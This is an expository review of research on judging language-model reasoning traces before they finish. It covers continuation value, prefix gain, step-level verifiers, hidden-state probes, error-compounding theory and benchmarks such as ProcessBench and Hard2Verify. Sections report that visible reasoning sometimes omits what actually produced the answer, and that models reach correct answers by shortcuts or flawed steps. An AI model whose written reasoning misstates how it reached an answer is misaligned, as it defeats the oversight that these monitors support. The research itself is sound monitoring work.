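# Judging whether AI reasoning is correct before it reaches an answer

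## What it means for unfinished reasoning to be correct

A reasoning model is a language model that writes intermediate work before answering. On a competition problem, it may restate the question, try a method, drop it, try another and check a few numbers, all in ordinary text. The complete text of one attempt is a trace, and a trace cut off before its answer is a prefix. A monitor is a program that judges whether the reasoning is going wrong by examining a prefix or the model's internal activity as it writes.

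When a problem has a known answer, researchers can judge a finished reasoning trace simply by comparing its answer with the known one, but an unfinished trace has no answer to compare. It might count as correct because every step follows from the ones before, because the model will probably go on to reach the right answer, or because the reasoning so far has made the right answer more likely than it was at the start. These properties differ, so a monitor built to detect one can look poor when researchers score it on another.

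### Traces and steps

A model writes a trace one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each at random from a probability distribution that depends on the problem and everything written so far. It cannot erase earlier tokens, so if it corrects a mistake, the correction comes later in the trace and the mistake remains. Because the draws are random, the same prefix can continue in many ways, some of which lead to a correct answer and some to a wrong one.

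Reasoning traces are long, and a fair share of a trace is exploration, so a step may be a proposal that the model later abandons. *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,920 traces from the open model nemotron-3-super on AIME 2026, a school mathematics competition with integer answers, and they averaged 13,025 tokens. *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (Hwang, Yun and colleagues, 2026) used three language models to label the role of sampled steps in traces of more than 300 steps. In one of its two datasets, planning made up 33% of the opening steps and 6% of the closing ones. Deduction peaked at 54% in the middle, where another 14% of steps were backtracking.

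Nobody has settled what counts as one step. The usual rule is to cut at blank lines. Hwang and colleagues found that only 33.5% of the blank lines they sampled in one dataset, and 28.0% in the other, marked a change of thought. Changes in the middle of a step were much rarer, at 2.5% and 1.0%, so the rule mostly errs by cutting too often. *StepWiser* (2025) gives a typical case in which the model puts blank lines around an equation, and the rule separates the equation from the sentence that explains it. *StepWiser* instead teaches the model to mark its own steps. Wang and colleagues cut only where a blank line follows the end of a sentence. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues merge neighbouring blocks until each step has at least 400 tokens.

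The average nemotron trace has about 154 steps under the rule that Wang and colleagues used, but could have at most 32 under the 400-token rule. Error rates per step from one study therefore do not apply to another, and a warning that comes "two steps early" may come two short paragraphs or two pages early.

Limited access to reasoning traces is a further constraint. For *TRACES*, Belkhiter, Tirupathi and colleagues (2026) used open models, whose full traces anyone can read, because many leading closed models show users only a summary.

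### Why anyone wants a verdict before the end

The most obvious reason to judge reasoning before it finishes is to save tokens. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) describes a run in which DeepSeek V4 Pro spent 94,254 tokens on a problem it got wrong, against 18,599 on a different problem it got right. This is only one pair of runs, but it shows how many tokens a failing trace can use. Belkhiter and colleagues cut token use by 20–50% on standard benchmarks at comparable accuracy by stopping traces early. However, their savings come from stopping traces that already have their answer, which is easier than stopping a trace because it is failing. In the traces that ended correctly, the models reached the right answer about a third of the way through on average and then kept checking.

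In *PROCESSBENCH*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) present 3,400 solutions in which human experts marked the earliest error. They built the collection to help automate error-finding, because people will have to supervise systems whose work they cannot easily check. This difficulty arose in their own project, where annotators with doctoral-level mathematics hesitated so much over the olympiad problems that the organisers gave them reference solutions.

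In training, a reward for the final answer gives only one signal for thousands of tokens, and if every attempt at a problem fails, the reward doesn't distinguish between them. In *From Correctness to Utility*, Zhou, Cao and Ye (2026) gathered 5,700 problems that their base model had failed to solve in any of 16 attempts. At first, the model learned very little from final-answer rewards on these problems, but scores for prefixes still ranked some failed attempts above others.

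### Three senses of "correct"

Suppose the problem is to add up the integers from 1 to 20 that are not divisible by 3. All twenty integers total 210. The multiples of 3 (3, 6, 9, 12, 15 and 18) total 63. The answer is 210 minus 63, or 147.

A step has **local validity** if it follows from the problem and the steps before it. "The total is 210" is valid, and so is "20 is even", although it doesn't help solve the problem. "The total is 200" is invalid. The ProcessBench guidelines list wrong calculations, bad inferences, misunderstood concepts and missing justifications as typical failures of validity.

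People disagree about whether a step is correct if it follows logically from an earlier error. Suppose a trace wrongly puts the total at 200, then subtracts 63 to get 137. The subtraction is valid, but it starts from a wrong number. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of step-by-step labels on open-ended competition mathematics, counts any step based on an incorrect step as incorrect, so this trace would have two incorrect steps. It would have only one if the subtraction were judged only by whether it follows from the line before. ProcessBench avoids the dispute by asking only for the earliest error.

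**Continuation value** is the probability that a given model, continuing from a prefix, ends with a correct answer. Researchers estimate it by sampling many continuations and calculating the fraction that end correctly. It depends on both the prefix and the model. If a prefix wrongly states that "the total is 200", a model that adds the numbers again may still reach the correct answer, while one that never checks earlier steps may not.

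**Prefix gain**, the measure that Zhou and colleagues propose, compares that probability with the same model's chance of solving the problem with no prefix at all:

gain = (chance of success from the prefix) − (chance of success from scratch)

The three measures can give different results, as this example with invented figures shows. Suppose a weak model solves the sum 60% of the time from scratch and a strong one 98%.

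| Opening line | Locally valid? | Weak model: value (gain) | Strong model: value (gain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 0.60 (0) | 0.98 (0) |
| "The total is 210" | Yes | 0.85 (+0.25) | 0.99 (+0.01) |
| "20 is even" | Yes | 0.60 (0) | 0.98 (0) |
| "The total is 200" | No | 0.20 (−0.40) | 0.93 (−0.05) |

With the strong model, "the total is 200" is plainly wrong, but the trace will very probably still reach the right answer. A monitor that checks validity should therefore raise an alarm, while one that forecasts whether the answer will be right should not. "20 is even" has a continuation value of 0.98 only because the problem is easy. Gain removes this distortion. On a very hard problem, a good idea might raise the chance of success from 2% to 10%, which leaves a low value but is a real gain. Gain still depends on which model is solving the problem. Zhou and colleagues measured it with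 six small models and found that the models' average curves agreed closely, but their estimates for individual prefixes agreed only moderately.

Valid steps also guarantee less in a prefix than in a finished trace. If every step of a finished solution follows from the problem, including the answer, then the answer is right. Zheng and colleagues discarded the under 1% of solutions that had a wrong answer but no error that annotators could find. A prefix with only valid steps can still lead to a wrong answer, because the next step may contain an error. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) even reports a non-trivial number of traces that moved from a correct intermediate answer to a wrong one. *ARBOR* (2026), a system for locating failures in long traces, therefore tests separately whether a deduction is sound and whether a solution is still reachable from the current line of attack.

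### Right answers from wrong steps

A trace can also reach the right answer through incorrect steps. For example, it could put the total at 200, add the multiples of 3 to get 53, and subtract to get 147. The first two numbers are both wrong, but the errors cancel, so anyone who marks only the answer would give full credit.

Models often reach correct answers through flawed reasoning, and they do so more often on harder problems. Among ProcessBench solutions with correct final answers, annotators found an erroneous step in 3.5% on grade-school problems, 18.8% and 32.2% on two harder sets, and 51.8% on the hardest. Those solutions came from open models released in 2024 or earlier. Wang and colleagues used a panel of language models to judge the newer nemotron traces, and the panel still flagged about one defect per trace with a correct answer, compared with nearly five per trace with a wrong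 answer. These counts are the panel's opinions and were not checked against human labels.

*ReasoningFlow* (2026) traced which reasoning steps feed into the final answer and found that about 89% of the erroneous steps did not feed into any answer. The share varied considerably by model and task, and was low on competition problems for models that do not write long exploratory traces.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) judged that between 8.2% and 44.1% of frontier models' correct answers on hard science and mathematics questions came from shortcuts such as guessing, or searching numerically until something fits. The range is rough, because their automatic judge agreed with human experts about three quarters of the time. In one case, a model had to find six consecutive primes with a given product. It took the sixth root of the product to estimate their size,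 then tried nearby primes until the product matched. Since a number has only one prime factorisation, the match proves the answer. The researchers object that the model skipped the number theory the question was meant to test, but a monitor of validity or of continuation value would not be expected to flag that.

A proof may have no short answer to mark, so graders must read the argument. *QED-Nano* (2026) scores proofs from 0 to 7 against a rubric, and *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) has the grader give an assessment and the index of the first erroneous step. Continuation value still makes sense for a half-written proof, but only once someone has decided what counts as a successful ending, which means judging what makes a proof valid.

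### Four kinds of monitor

A step-level verifier addresses local validity by reading the problem and the text so far and giving each step a verdict or score. Some verifiers output only a number, while others write a critique before scoring. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses this division to organise the field. A process reward model (PRM) is a model that learns to score steps. The term covers both models that estimate validity, which learn from human judgements of steps, and models that estimate continuation value, which learn from how often a step led to a right answer.

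A prefix scorer also reads text, but it predicts how the reasoning will end. It outputs a probability or a ranking, which usually reflects continuation value. *The Tell-Tale Trace* (2026) describes a scorer that uses how the visible reasoning is organised. The scorer that Zhou and colleagues trained ranks prefixes by gain rather than by continuation value. Any monitor that reads only text relies on the text containing the reasoning behind the answer, but sometimes the text leaves it out. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), the final number could not have come from the visible reasoning in 434 of 697 wrong traces on a counting task.

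A hidden-state probe is a small classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input. Outsiders can't use one on a closed model because they don't have access to its activations. A probe typically estimates the probability that the answer will be right, so it too estimates continuation value, although researchers can train probes on other labels.

A formal proof checker reads a proof written in a language with exact rules, such as Lean, and accepts or rejects each inference. It checks only local validity, so an accepted step is valid as formally stated, but its acceptance doesn't show whether the model will finish the proof. Reasoning in ordinary prose must first be translated into the formal language, and the translation can introduce errors.

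### Measuring a monitor

For a monitor meant to catch traces that will end in a wrong answer, **recall** is the share of failing traces that it flags. The **false alarm rate** is the share of successful traces that it flags, and **precision** is the share of flagged traces that fail. All three depend on the alarm threshold the operator sets. **AUROC**, which does not depend on a threshold, is the probability that the monitor rates a random failing trace as riskier than a random successful one, where 0.5 is chance level. A hidden-state probe that Subhnil and colleagues trained to predict whether the final answer would be correct had an AUROC of 0.81.

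A monitor's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, depends on how often the model fails. If 100 of 1,000 traces fail, and a monitor flags 80% of the failures and 10% of the successes, it raises 80 true alarms and 90 false ones, so only 47% of its flags are correct. If half the traces failed, 89% of the same monitor's flags would be correct.

In *Detection Is Not Enough*, Hegde (2026) tested a monitor on traces by LLaMA-2-7B-chat, a small and by now very weak model, solving grade-school word problems. The monitor's AUROC was 0.741, and 87.6% of the traces it flagged were failures. That precision depended on the model failing 72% of the questions. The monitor caught about half the failures and flagged 18.3% of the successes, and at those same rates its precision would drop to about 23% on a model that fails one time in ten. The monitor was limited partly because 67.1% of the failures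 contained no false equation. In one problem, a farmer collects 16 eggs, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest at $2 each. The trace starts by multiplying 16 by 3, then does all its arithmetic correctly and reaches $82 instead of $18. A human grader would reject the multiplication as unwarranted, so this is a failure of local validity that an arithmetic check cannot detect.

The judging panel looked for defective steps in the 1,920 nemotron traces, but its flags were scored by whether the final answer was wrong. It flagged 877 traces, including 372 of the 384 that ended wrong, for a recall of 96.9% and a precision of 42%. The other 505 flags count as false alarms because those traces reached right answers, though some may well have contained defective steps.

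Whether 42% precision is good enough depends on what a flag triggers. Hegde calculates that if a retry repairs a fraction R of the wrong traces and spoils a fraction D of the right ones, flagging improves accuracy only when precision exceeds D/(R + D). Wang and colleagues had nemotron retry its flagged problems and told it where the suspect steps were. It repaired 146 of 372 wrong answers and spoiled 27 of 505 right ones, which puts the break-even precision at about 12%. Accuracy over all traces rose from 80.0% to 86.2%, but both versions of the experiment gave the model some feedback, so part of the rise may come from the second attempt alone.

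## Theory: what the first part of a trace can reveal about its end

Because a model draws its tokens at random, even a perfect monitor cannot predict with certainty from a prefix how the trace will end. At best, it can give the probability that the final answer will be correct.

### The best forecast from a prefix

Let Y be 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and let s_t be the prefix, meaning the problem plus the first t steps. The continuation value is

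V_t = E[Y | s_t]

where E stands for the average over all the ways the model might continue from s_t. Because Y is always 0 or 1, its average is the probability of a correct answer.

Suppose V_t is 0.7 and a monitor outputs q. The monitor's expected squared error is 0.7(1 − q)² + 0.3q², which is smallest when q = 0.7. The remaining error of 0.21 comes from tokens the model has not drawn yet. An operator could remove this randomness by making the model always take its most likely token. Every V_t would then be 0 or 1, but finding out which would usually require running the model to the end.

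Uncertainty about the outcome also limits how well a monitor can score. If half of all prefixes had a continuation value of 0.9 and the other half 0.5, a monitor that estimated every value exactly would have an AUROC of only 0.74, because some traces fail from a 0.9 prefix and many succeed from a 0.5 one. A middling AUROC early in a trace may therefore mean that the monitor is poor or that the outcome is still open.

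Access to the model's activations does not raise this limit. Subhnil and colleagues point out that the prefix fully determines the model's hidden states, so probing them gives no information that the prefix lacks, though it may give it in a more usable form.

The exact continuation value V_t also equals the average of V_(t+1) over the possible next steps. If the next step were bound to lower the chance of success, V_t would already be lower. But when researchers select only failed traces, the values do fall on average, so a chart of those traces can make the failures look more predictable than they were.

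### What final-answer labels teach a monitor

Rollouts can estimate V_t, but they take a lot of compute. A method that takes less is to collect finished traces, mark each answer right or wrong, copy that mark onto every prefix of the trace, and train a monitor to predict it. This seems crude because a prefix whose steps are all sound is labeled "wrong" if the model made a mistake later.

It works because the mislabelled cases average out. Suppose ten training traces begin with the same prefix and seven of them end correctly. The monitor receives the same input ten times, with seven 1s and three 0s, and the single output that minimises its loss is 0.7. Proposition 1 of Subhnil and colleagues is the general version. If h is what the monitor reads of the prefix (in their case, the hidden states up to step t), then the function with the lowest expected loss is

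g(h) = E[Y | h] = E[V_t | h]

This equals V_t only if h keeps everything in the prefix that is relevant to the outcome. The proposition also assumes unlimited data and a monitor flexible enough to represent any function. In practice, prefixes almost never repeat, so a monitor has to generalise from similar ones. Longer traces also have more weight in the average because each trace is counted once per step.

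*AutoPSV* (2024) contains an earlier form of this result, for squared error, and uses it to label steps without human help. It trains a scorer on final answers, tracks the score from step to step, and places the first error at the step where the score first drops by more than a set threshold. By the argument above, a drop means the step made a right answer less likely. This is weaker evidence of an invalid step than it looks, because a strong model's chance of a right answer may barely fall after an invalid step, as with the false total in the earlier example.

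### Why the unrecoverable step depends on what comes later

It would be more useful to know exactly where a failing trace was lost. A low continuation value doesn't settle this, because the model may notice its mistake a page later and the value may climb again. Subhnil and colleagues therefore look at the highest value at the current step or any later one:

M_t = max(V_t, V_(t+1), …, V_T)

where T is the last step. In a trace that ended wrong, they define the unrecoverable step as the first step at which M_t is 0.1 or less. After that step, the trace never again has more than a one-in-ten chance of success.

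Their Proposition 2 concerns whether a monitor that reads only the prefix can compute M_t. A function f with f(s_t) = M_t exists only if

Var(M_t | s_t) = 0

that is, only if every failing continuation of the prefix has the same M_t. If some failing continuations rally before they fail and others never do, then one and the same text has several values of M_t, and no function of the text can return all of them. The same goes for the position of the unrecoverable step. More training data, better labels or a different loss function would not help.

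The averaging rule for V_t shows how large the ambiguity can get. Take a prefix with a value of 0.05. Its value can climb back above 0.1 in at most half of all continuations, since otherwise the average chance of success would exceed 0.05. Among the continuations that end wrong, the limit works out at about 47%. So in the worst case, the point of no return has already passed in roughly half of the failing traces that share this prefix, and still lies ahead in the other half. For a prefix with a value of 0.01 the limit is about 9%, so the ambiguity shrinks as a trace gets closer to hopeless. (Many sequential tests, which decide when accumulating evidence justifies an alarm, rest on the same inequality.)

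These are upper limits, and the true spread could be much smaller. Subhnil and colleagues did not measure the variance of M_t, and they caution that a continuation value strictly between 0 and 1 does not determine that variance, so they do not use Proposition 2 to explain why their probes had trouble finding the unrecoverable step. The proposition rules out only exact recovery, so a monitor could still estimate the average of M_t or the probability that the point of no return has passed.

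### The argument that errors must compound

A common argument implies that long traces almost never succeed, whatever a monitor does. If each step independently goes wrong with probability e, and nothing repairs a mistake, then all n steps are correct with probability (1 − e)^n. With a 1% error rate, that probability is about 37% for 100 steps and below 1% for 500.

*Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) traces the argument to Yann LeCun, who in 2023 called such models "exponentially diverging diffusion processes", and to a more formal treatment by Nouha Dziri and colleagues in the same year. Assuming that errors are independent may understate the problem. Models train on text written by people, but when they generate, they continue their own text, including its mistakes. If each mistake raises the error rate of everything after it, total error grows with the square of the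 length, and *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) measured this kind of growth. In the arithmetic paper, models got the last digit of a product right more often when they were given the correct earlier digits, even though the last digit depends only on the last digits of the two factors. The paper suggests that wrong digits may act as a cue for the model to keep producing wrong output.

Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, proves a version of the exponential decay under the assumption that later tokens never undo an earlier error. What the result means depends on the definition of an error. If any departure from a reference text counts, the assumption holds trivially, but even a harmless rewording is a failure. If only meaning matters, an error has to be a step after which the right answer can no longer be reached. The theorem then implies that unrecoverable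 errors accumulate when every step carries some minimum risk of one. That is hard to dispute, but the theorem doesn't establish how large the risk is. Majumdar also shows that a perfect checker, which inspects the text and undoes any deviation, reduces the extra damage from earlier errors. He expects such checkers to be feasible for code, where correctness depends mostly on nearby text, but not for poetry.

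Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, dispute the idea that every token carries the same risk of error. They cite measurements in which only about 9% of tokens depend on distant context, and they treat the rest as nearly safe. The chance of producing 100 tokens without an error is 37% if every token carries a 1% risk, but 91% if only 9 of them do and the others carry none. A constant 9% share still produces exponential decay, though more slowly. The decay stops being exponential only if the number of risky tokens grows more slowly than the text. Arbuzov and colleagues hypothesise that it does, but they acknowledge that nobody has measured the quantities in their model together on one benchmark.

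An engineer can also catch errors before they enter the text. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) splits a task into minimal steps and votes among several samples at each step. If each of three samples independently errs 1% of the time, the majority is wrong about 0.03% of the time, and 100 steps all succeed 97% of the time. Voting requires steps small enough for the samples to be comparable, and it fails when the samples make the same mistake.

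The judging panel flagged defects even in nemotron traces with correct answers. This is the simplest evidence against the no-repair assumption, because if every error led to a wrong answer, those traces would contain no errors.

### A toy model with repair

Suppose a trace is always in one of two states, on track or in error, and that its answer is right if it is on track at the last step. At each step, a trace that is on track falls into error with probability e, and a trace in error gets back on track with probability r. If p_t is the probability of being in error after t steps, then

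p_(t+1) = (1 − r)p_t + e(1 − p_t)

The probability settles at the level where as many traces enter error as leave it, so e(1 − p) = rp, which gives

p = e/(e + r)

With e = 0.01 and r = 0.09, the long-run share of time in error is 0.01/0.10, or 10%. A trace that starts on track has a 6.5% chance of being in error after 10 steps and an 8.8% chance after 20, and the chance then levels off just below 10%. After 100 steps, about 90% of traces are on track, compared with 37% without repair. Still, only 37% have no invalid steps, because repair doesn't delete the bad step.

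The model also shows what an error implies about the end of the trace. The table gives the chance of a right answer, assuming a monitor has identified the current state perfectly.

| Steps left | With repair: on track now | With repair: in error now | No repair: on track now | No repair: in error now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95.9% | 36.9% | 95.1% | 0% |
| 10 | 93.5% | 58.6% | 90.4% | 0% |
| 20 | 91.2% | 79.1% | 81.8% | 0% |
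| 50 | 90.1% | 89.5% | 60.5% | 0% |

If errors are never repaired, a single error determines the outcome, however far it is from the end. But if repair shrinks the difference in the chance of success between the two states by a tenth at every step, an error 50 steps from the end lowers that chance by only about half a percentage point. A validity checker could then be right about every such error and still be almost useless for predicting whether the answer is correct.

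Real traces break most of the model's assumptions. Error rates vary because some passages are harder than others. Repair probably gets harder as more steps build on a mistake, though many mistakes need no repair because nothing depends on them. Problems also differ in difficulty, and r may be close to zero on those beyond the AI's ability. An early error can therefore be informative because it suggests that the problem is too hard for the AI. The value r = 0.09 is arbitrary, and measured recovery rates come from experiments that insert mistakes on purpose.

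Researchers have applied the same mathematics to models that revise a whole answer several times, treating each revision as one step. *Correction and Corruption* (2026) tracks how often a revision fixes a wrong answer and how often it spoils a right one, and reports that Liu and Meng independently built a two-state model from the same two rates. In *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025), accuracy approaches 100% if revision never spoils a right answer, and a lower limit otherwise.

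### Whether step labels add information

Step labels cost far more than final-answer labels. Proposition 1 implies that a monitor that forecasts the answer needs only final-answer labels, given enough traces. Theorists have mostly studied the number of traces required in a related problem, where a learner must work out from stored attempts how to choose good steps. Each step earns a reward. Under process supervision the learner sees the reward for every step, while under outcome supervision it sees only one figure for the whole attempt.

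Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that learning from outcomes is not much harder than learning from step-by-step supervision when each attempt's recorded total is the sum of its step rewards. Their learner fits a reward to each kind of step so that the sums match the recorded totals. An overestimate at one step can cancel an underestimate at another, but if many attempts pass through the same intermediate state and then diverge, errors that cancel along one route show up along others. The number of attempts required therefore grows only polynomially with the number of steps H.

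The proof requires stored attempts that cover the relevant states well. This condition is hard to meet for language models because a trace's state is everything written so far, and two traces rarely share a state. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that, at the token level, their condition amounts to covering whole trajectories, which can be exponentially harder.

Adding up rewards is also a poor description of a proof, because one bad step invalidates the whole proof. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) shows that when rewards are summed over H steps, final labels are worse than step labels by a factor of H. If success requires every step to be right, the learner may need on the order of 2^H attempts, even with good coverage of individual states. This is like opening a combination lock with H two-way switches, which has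 about a million combinations when H is 20. Step labels would reveal whether each switch was set correctly, while final labels reveal only whether the lock opened. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) studies learners that gather their own attempts. It likewise finds that outcome feedback is efficient under a coverage condition, but constructs a two-step problem on which it is exponentially worse than step feedback.

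When later steps can repair errors, early steps are even harder to judge from final labels. In the toy model, detecting the effect of an error 50 steps from the end would take tens of thousands of finished traces. In *The Critical Horizon*, Emadi (2026) proves that the signal from a step fades exponentially with distance from the end whenever different intermediate states lead to overlapping futures. In one example, a tenth of the signal is lost at each step, and a million labelled outcomes are enough to assess steps up to about 110 from the end. If three tenths is lost at each step, the same number of outcomes is enough only for steps up to 32 from the end. With a labelled checkpoint partway through the trace, the distance for earlier steps is measured from the checkpoint instead of the end.

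Rollouts can turn final answers into scores for individual steps. Jia and colleagues prove that the right score for a step is its advantage, which for a reasoning trace is V_t − V_(t−1), the change the step makes to the chance of success. Summed from the start, these changes equal V_t − V_0, the prefix gain from the previous section. Rewarding the value V_t itself can lead a learner to the wrong policy, because a step then gets credit for a strong position that earlier steps created.

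None of this shows that final labels can teach a monitor local validity. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, work out when they must. Their verifier writes out its reasoning about a finished solution and then judges the answer. The information which that reasoning contains about the validity of the steps is at least

(uncertainty about the answer before the reasoning) − (uncertainty from the verifier's mistakes) − (uncertainty about the answer that remains once every step label is known)

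If half the solutions are right, the first term is 1 bit. If the verifier errs 10% of the time, the second term subtracts 0.47 bits. If perfect step labels would still leave a 10% doubt about the answer, the third term subtracts another 0.47, leaving a guarantee of only 0.06 bits. Fan and colleagues expect the third term to be small in mathematics, but that is doubtful for hard problems, where ProcessBench showed that correct answers often follow from flawed steps.

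In practice, their method does better than the bound guarantees. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 3,200 solutions with final labels only, and its ProcessBench score, which combines accuracy on flawed and flawless solutions, rose from 60.3 to 85.2. Among the models they compared it with, the best one trained on step labels scored 78.3. When they applied *AutoPSV*'s method to a sibling model with the same number of final labels, it scored 28.6. The most likely reason for the difference is that the first model could already check steps somewhat, and training on final labels rewarded it for checking carefully, whereas *AutoPSV* relies on drops in a forecast, which are a poor guide to which step is invalid.

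## Tests against labelled mistakes: how well step-level verifiers find errors

The most direct way to test a step-level verifier is to give it solutions in which people have already marked the mistakes and count how often it finds them. Several groups have built collections of such solutions, and the best verifiers now do well on some of these collections, though mostly under conditions that an early monitor would not have.

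### Scores and critiques

Zheng and colleagues built a verifier that outputs only a score for each step. They started with Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a small open mathematics model, and replaced the layer that predicts the next token with one that rates a step as correct or incorrect. They read the rating at the line break that ends each step and took the earliest step rated incorrect as the verifier's prediction of the first error.

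Other verifiers, usually called critics, write out their checks before giving a verdict. A critic is often an ordinary language model given the problem, the solution in numbered paragraphs, and an instruction to return the number of the earliest wrong paragraph, or −1 if there is none. One ProcessBench solution contains the false identity cos θ = cos(180° − θ). The open model QwQ-32B-Preview, used as a critic, tested the identity with θ = 30°, found that the two sides had opposite signs, and returned the correct paragraph number.

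Critiques use many more tokens than scores, but they let the verifier recompute parts of the solution. In the *Hard2Verify* experiments, the open model gpt-oss-120B scored 61.5 at judging steps on its lowest reasoning setting and 74.6 on its highest. A majority vote over as many as 16 quick verdicts from a smaller model in the same family barely helped.

### Where the labels came from

The first scoring verifiers relied on human labels. *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) credits Uesato and colleagues (2022) with the first comprehensive comparison of feedback on steps and feedback on final answers. For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman and colleagues (2023) then collected about 800,000 human labels on model-written steps for problems from MATH, a set of competition questions. Their dataset, PRM800K, is still a standard source of training data.

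Human labels at that scale are expensive, so many later groups derived labels from rollouts instead. Zheng and colleagues trained a verifier on PRM800K that averaged 56.5 on ProcessBench, while the best of five other open scoring verifiers they tested averaged 42.1. Some of that gap may come from differences in the underlying models.

PRM800K can also train a critic, which reasons in writing before it labels the steps. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues used the dataset to train Qwen3-4B, a newer and smaller model than the scoring verifier, and it reached 83.0 on ProcessBench. Qwen3-4B had scored 74.3 before this training, so most of its advantage over the scoring verifier did not come from the labels.

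### How the tests work

For ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues took problems from GSM8K (grade-school word problems), MATH, and the harder OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Twelve open models wrote the solutions. Because models break paragraphs in different places, another model re-divided the solutions into comparable steps.

Three experts labelled each solution. If they disagreed, a fourth and then a fifth joined until three gave the same answer. The organisers discarded the roughly 30% of solutions on which no three experts agreed. Among the solutions they kept, the first three experts all agreed on only 47.8% of the flawed Omni-MATH ones, compared with 95.9% of the flawless grade-school ones. Discarding solutions that experts couldn't agree on probably makes the benchmark easier than real checking.

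A verifier gets credit for a flawed solution only if it names exactly the step that the experts marked, and for a flawless solution only if it accepts every step. If a and b are the two accuracies, the benchmark's score is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2ab/(a + b)

On Omni-MATH, the verifier trained on PRM800K named the right step in 29.8% of flawed solutions and accepted 86.3% of flawless ones. Its F1 is therefore 2 × 29.8 × 86.3 / (29.8 + 86.3), or 44.3, whereas the ordinary average would be about 58. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower accuracy, so a verifier can't get a good score by accepting everything. (In most other fields, F1 combines precision and recall.)

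According to *Hard2Verify*, Song and colleagues (2025) built PRMBench by taking fully correct solutions from PRM800K, having a language model insert errors, and having people check the results. The location of each error is therefore known, but the errors may not resemble the ones models make on their own. PRMBench's default score counts only the altered steps as wrong, whereas *Hard2Verify* also counts every step that depends on an error.

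*Hard2Verify* uses natural mistakes by much stronger models. Its 80 problems come from recent contests such as the International Mathematical Olympiad and the Putnam competition, and most ask for proofs. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the 200 solutions, which contain 1,860 steps. Of the 52 annotators, 35 had at least a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field. The annotators took an average of 90 minutes to grade a solution and another 63 to review one, and they marked 42% of the steps as incorrect. The benchmark scores verifiers on three tasks: judging every step, deciding whether a solution contains any error, and identifying the first error. It reports the same harmonic mean as ProcessBench, along with balanced accuracy, the ordinary average of the two accuracies.

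The solutions in these benchmarks are short and tidy, averaging between five and nine steps in ProcessBench and about nine in *Hard2Verify*. In *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 1,236 longer traces, closer to raw reasoning, from QwQ-32B-Preview, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. The traces average 4,418 tokens and cover mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning. GPT-4 grouped the steps of each trace into sections, 16 on average, and annotators with master's degrees or doctorates marked which sections contained errors. Verifiers had to find all the faulty sections.

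### Whole solutions and prefixes

Critics read the whole solution in all of these tests. The ProcessBench and *Hard2Verify* prompts include every step. He and colleagues asked critics to mark all the faulty sections of a finished trace, and Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues used one whole-solution prompt layout when they ran critics on PRMBench. A critic judging step 3 may already have read a contradiction in step 8 or an implausible final answer. A monitor watching a trace in progress cannot use later steps or the final answer, so the critics' scores do not measure how well they would catch errors early. Developers could test this by showing critics one more step at a time, which would require a separate critique for every step.

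Scoring verifiers are a partial exception. Their underlying models process text from left to right, so a score read at the end of step 3 cannot depend on step 4, even if step 4 is in the input. The scores are the same as they would have been live, provided the operator fixed the alarm threshold in advance.

Scoring verifiers therefore provide the best evidence in these benchmarks about early detection, and they perform much worse than the critics. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, the strongest open scoring verifier on ProcessBench when *Hard2Verify* came out, scored 78.3 on ProcessBench but only 37.3 at finding first errors in *Hard2Verify*. It correctly located the first error in 28% of the flawed proofs and wrongly rejected 44% of the flawless ones.

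Judging a solution before it is finished would be useful if verifiers could do it reliably. In ProcessBench, many first errors occur in the opening steps, and in *Hard2Verify* they tend to come after a few correct steps, when much of the solution is still to be written.

Tests on short solutions can also understate the problem of false alarms. GPT-5 rejected at least one step in 14% of the flawless *Hard2Verify* proofs. If a flawless 150-step trace behaved like 16 such proofs, each with an independent 14% risk, GPT-5 would raise at least one false alarm in more than 90% of such traces. Real false alarms probably cluster on hard traces, which would lower that figure, but a false-alarm rate that is tolerable for a one-page proof may be too high for a trace of typical length.

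### Current scores

In October 2026, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues published scores for four commercial models used as critics. The table lists these scores with some older results. The *Hard2Verify* columns give the harmonic mean for identifying the first error and the balanced accuracy for deciding whether a solution contains any error.

| Verifier | Text available when judging a step | ProcessBench F1 | *Hard2Verify*: first error | *Hard2Verify*: any error |
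|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Prefix | 78.3 | 37.3 | 66.8 |
| o1-mini | Whole solution | 87.9 | – | – |
| GPT-5 | Whole solution | – | 69.7 | 89.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Whole solution | 84.9 | – | 83.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Whole solution | 84.5 | – | 81.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Whole solution | 84.7 | – | 86.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Whole solution | 79.8 | – | 85.5 |

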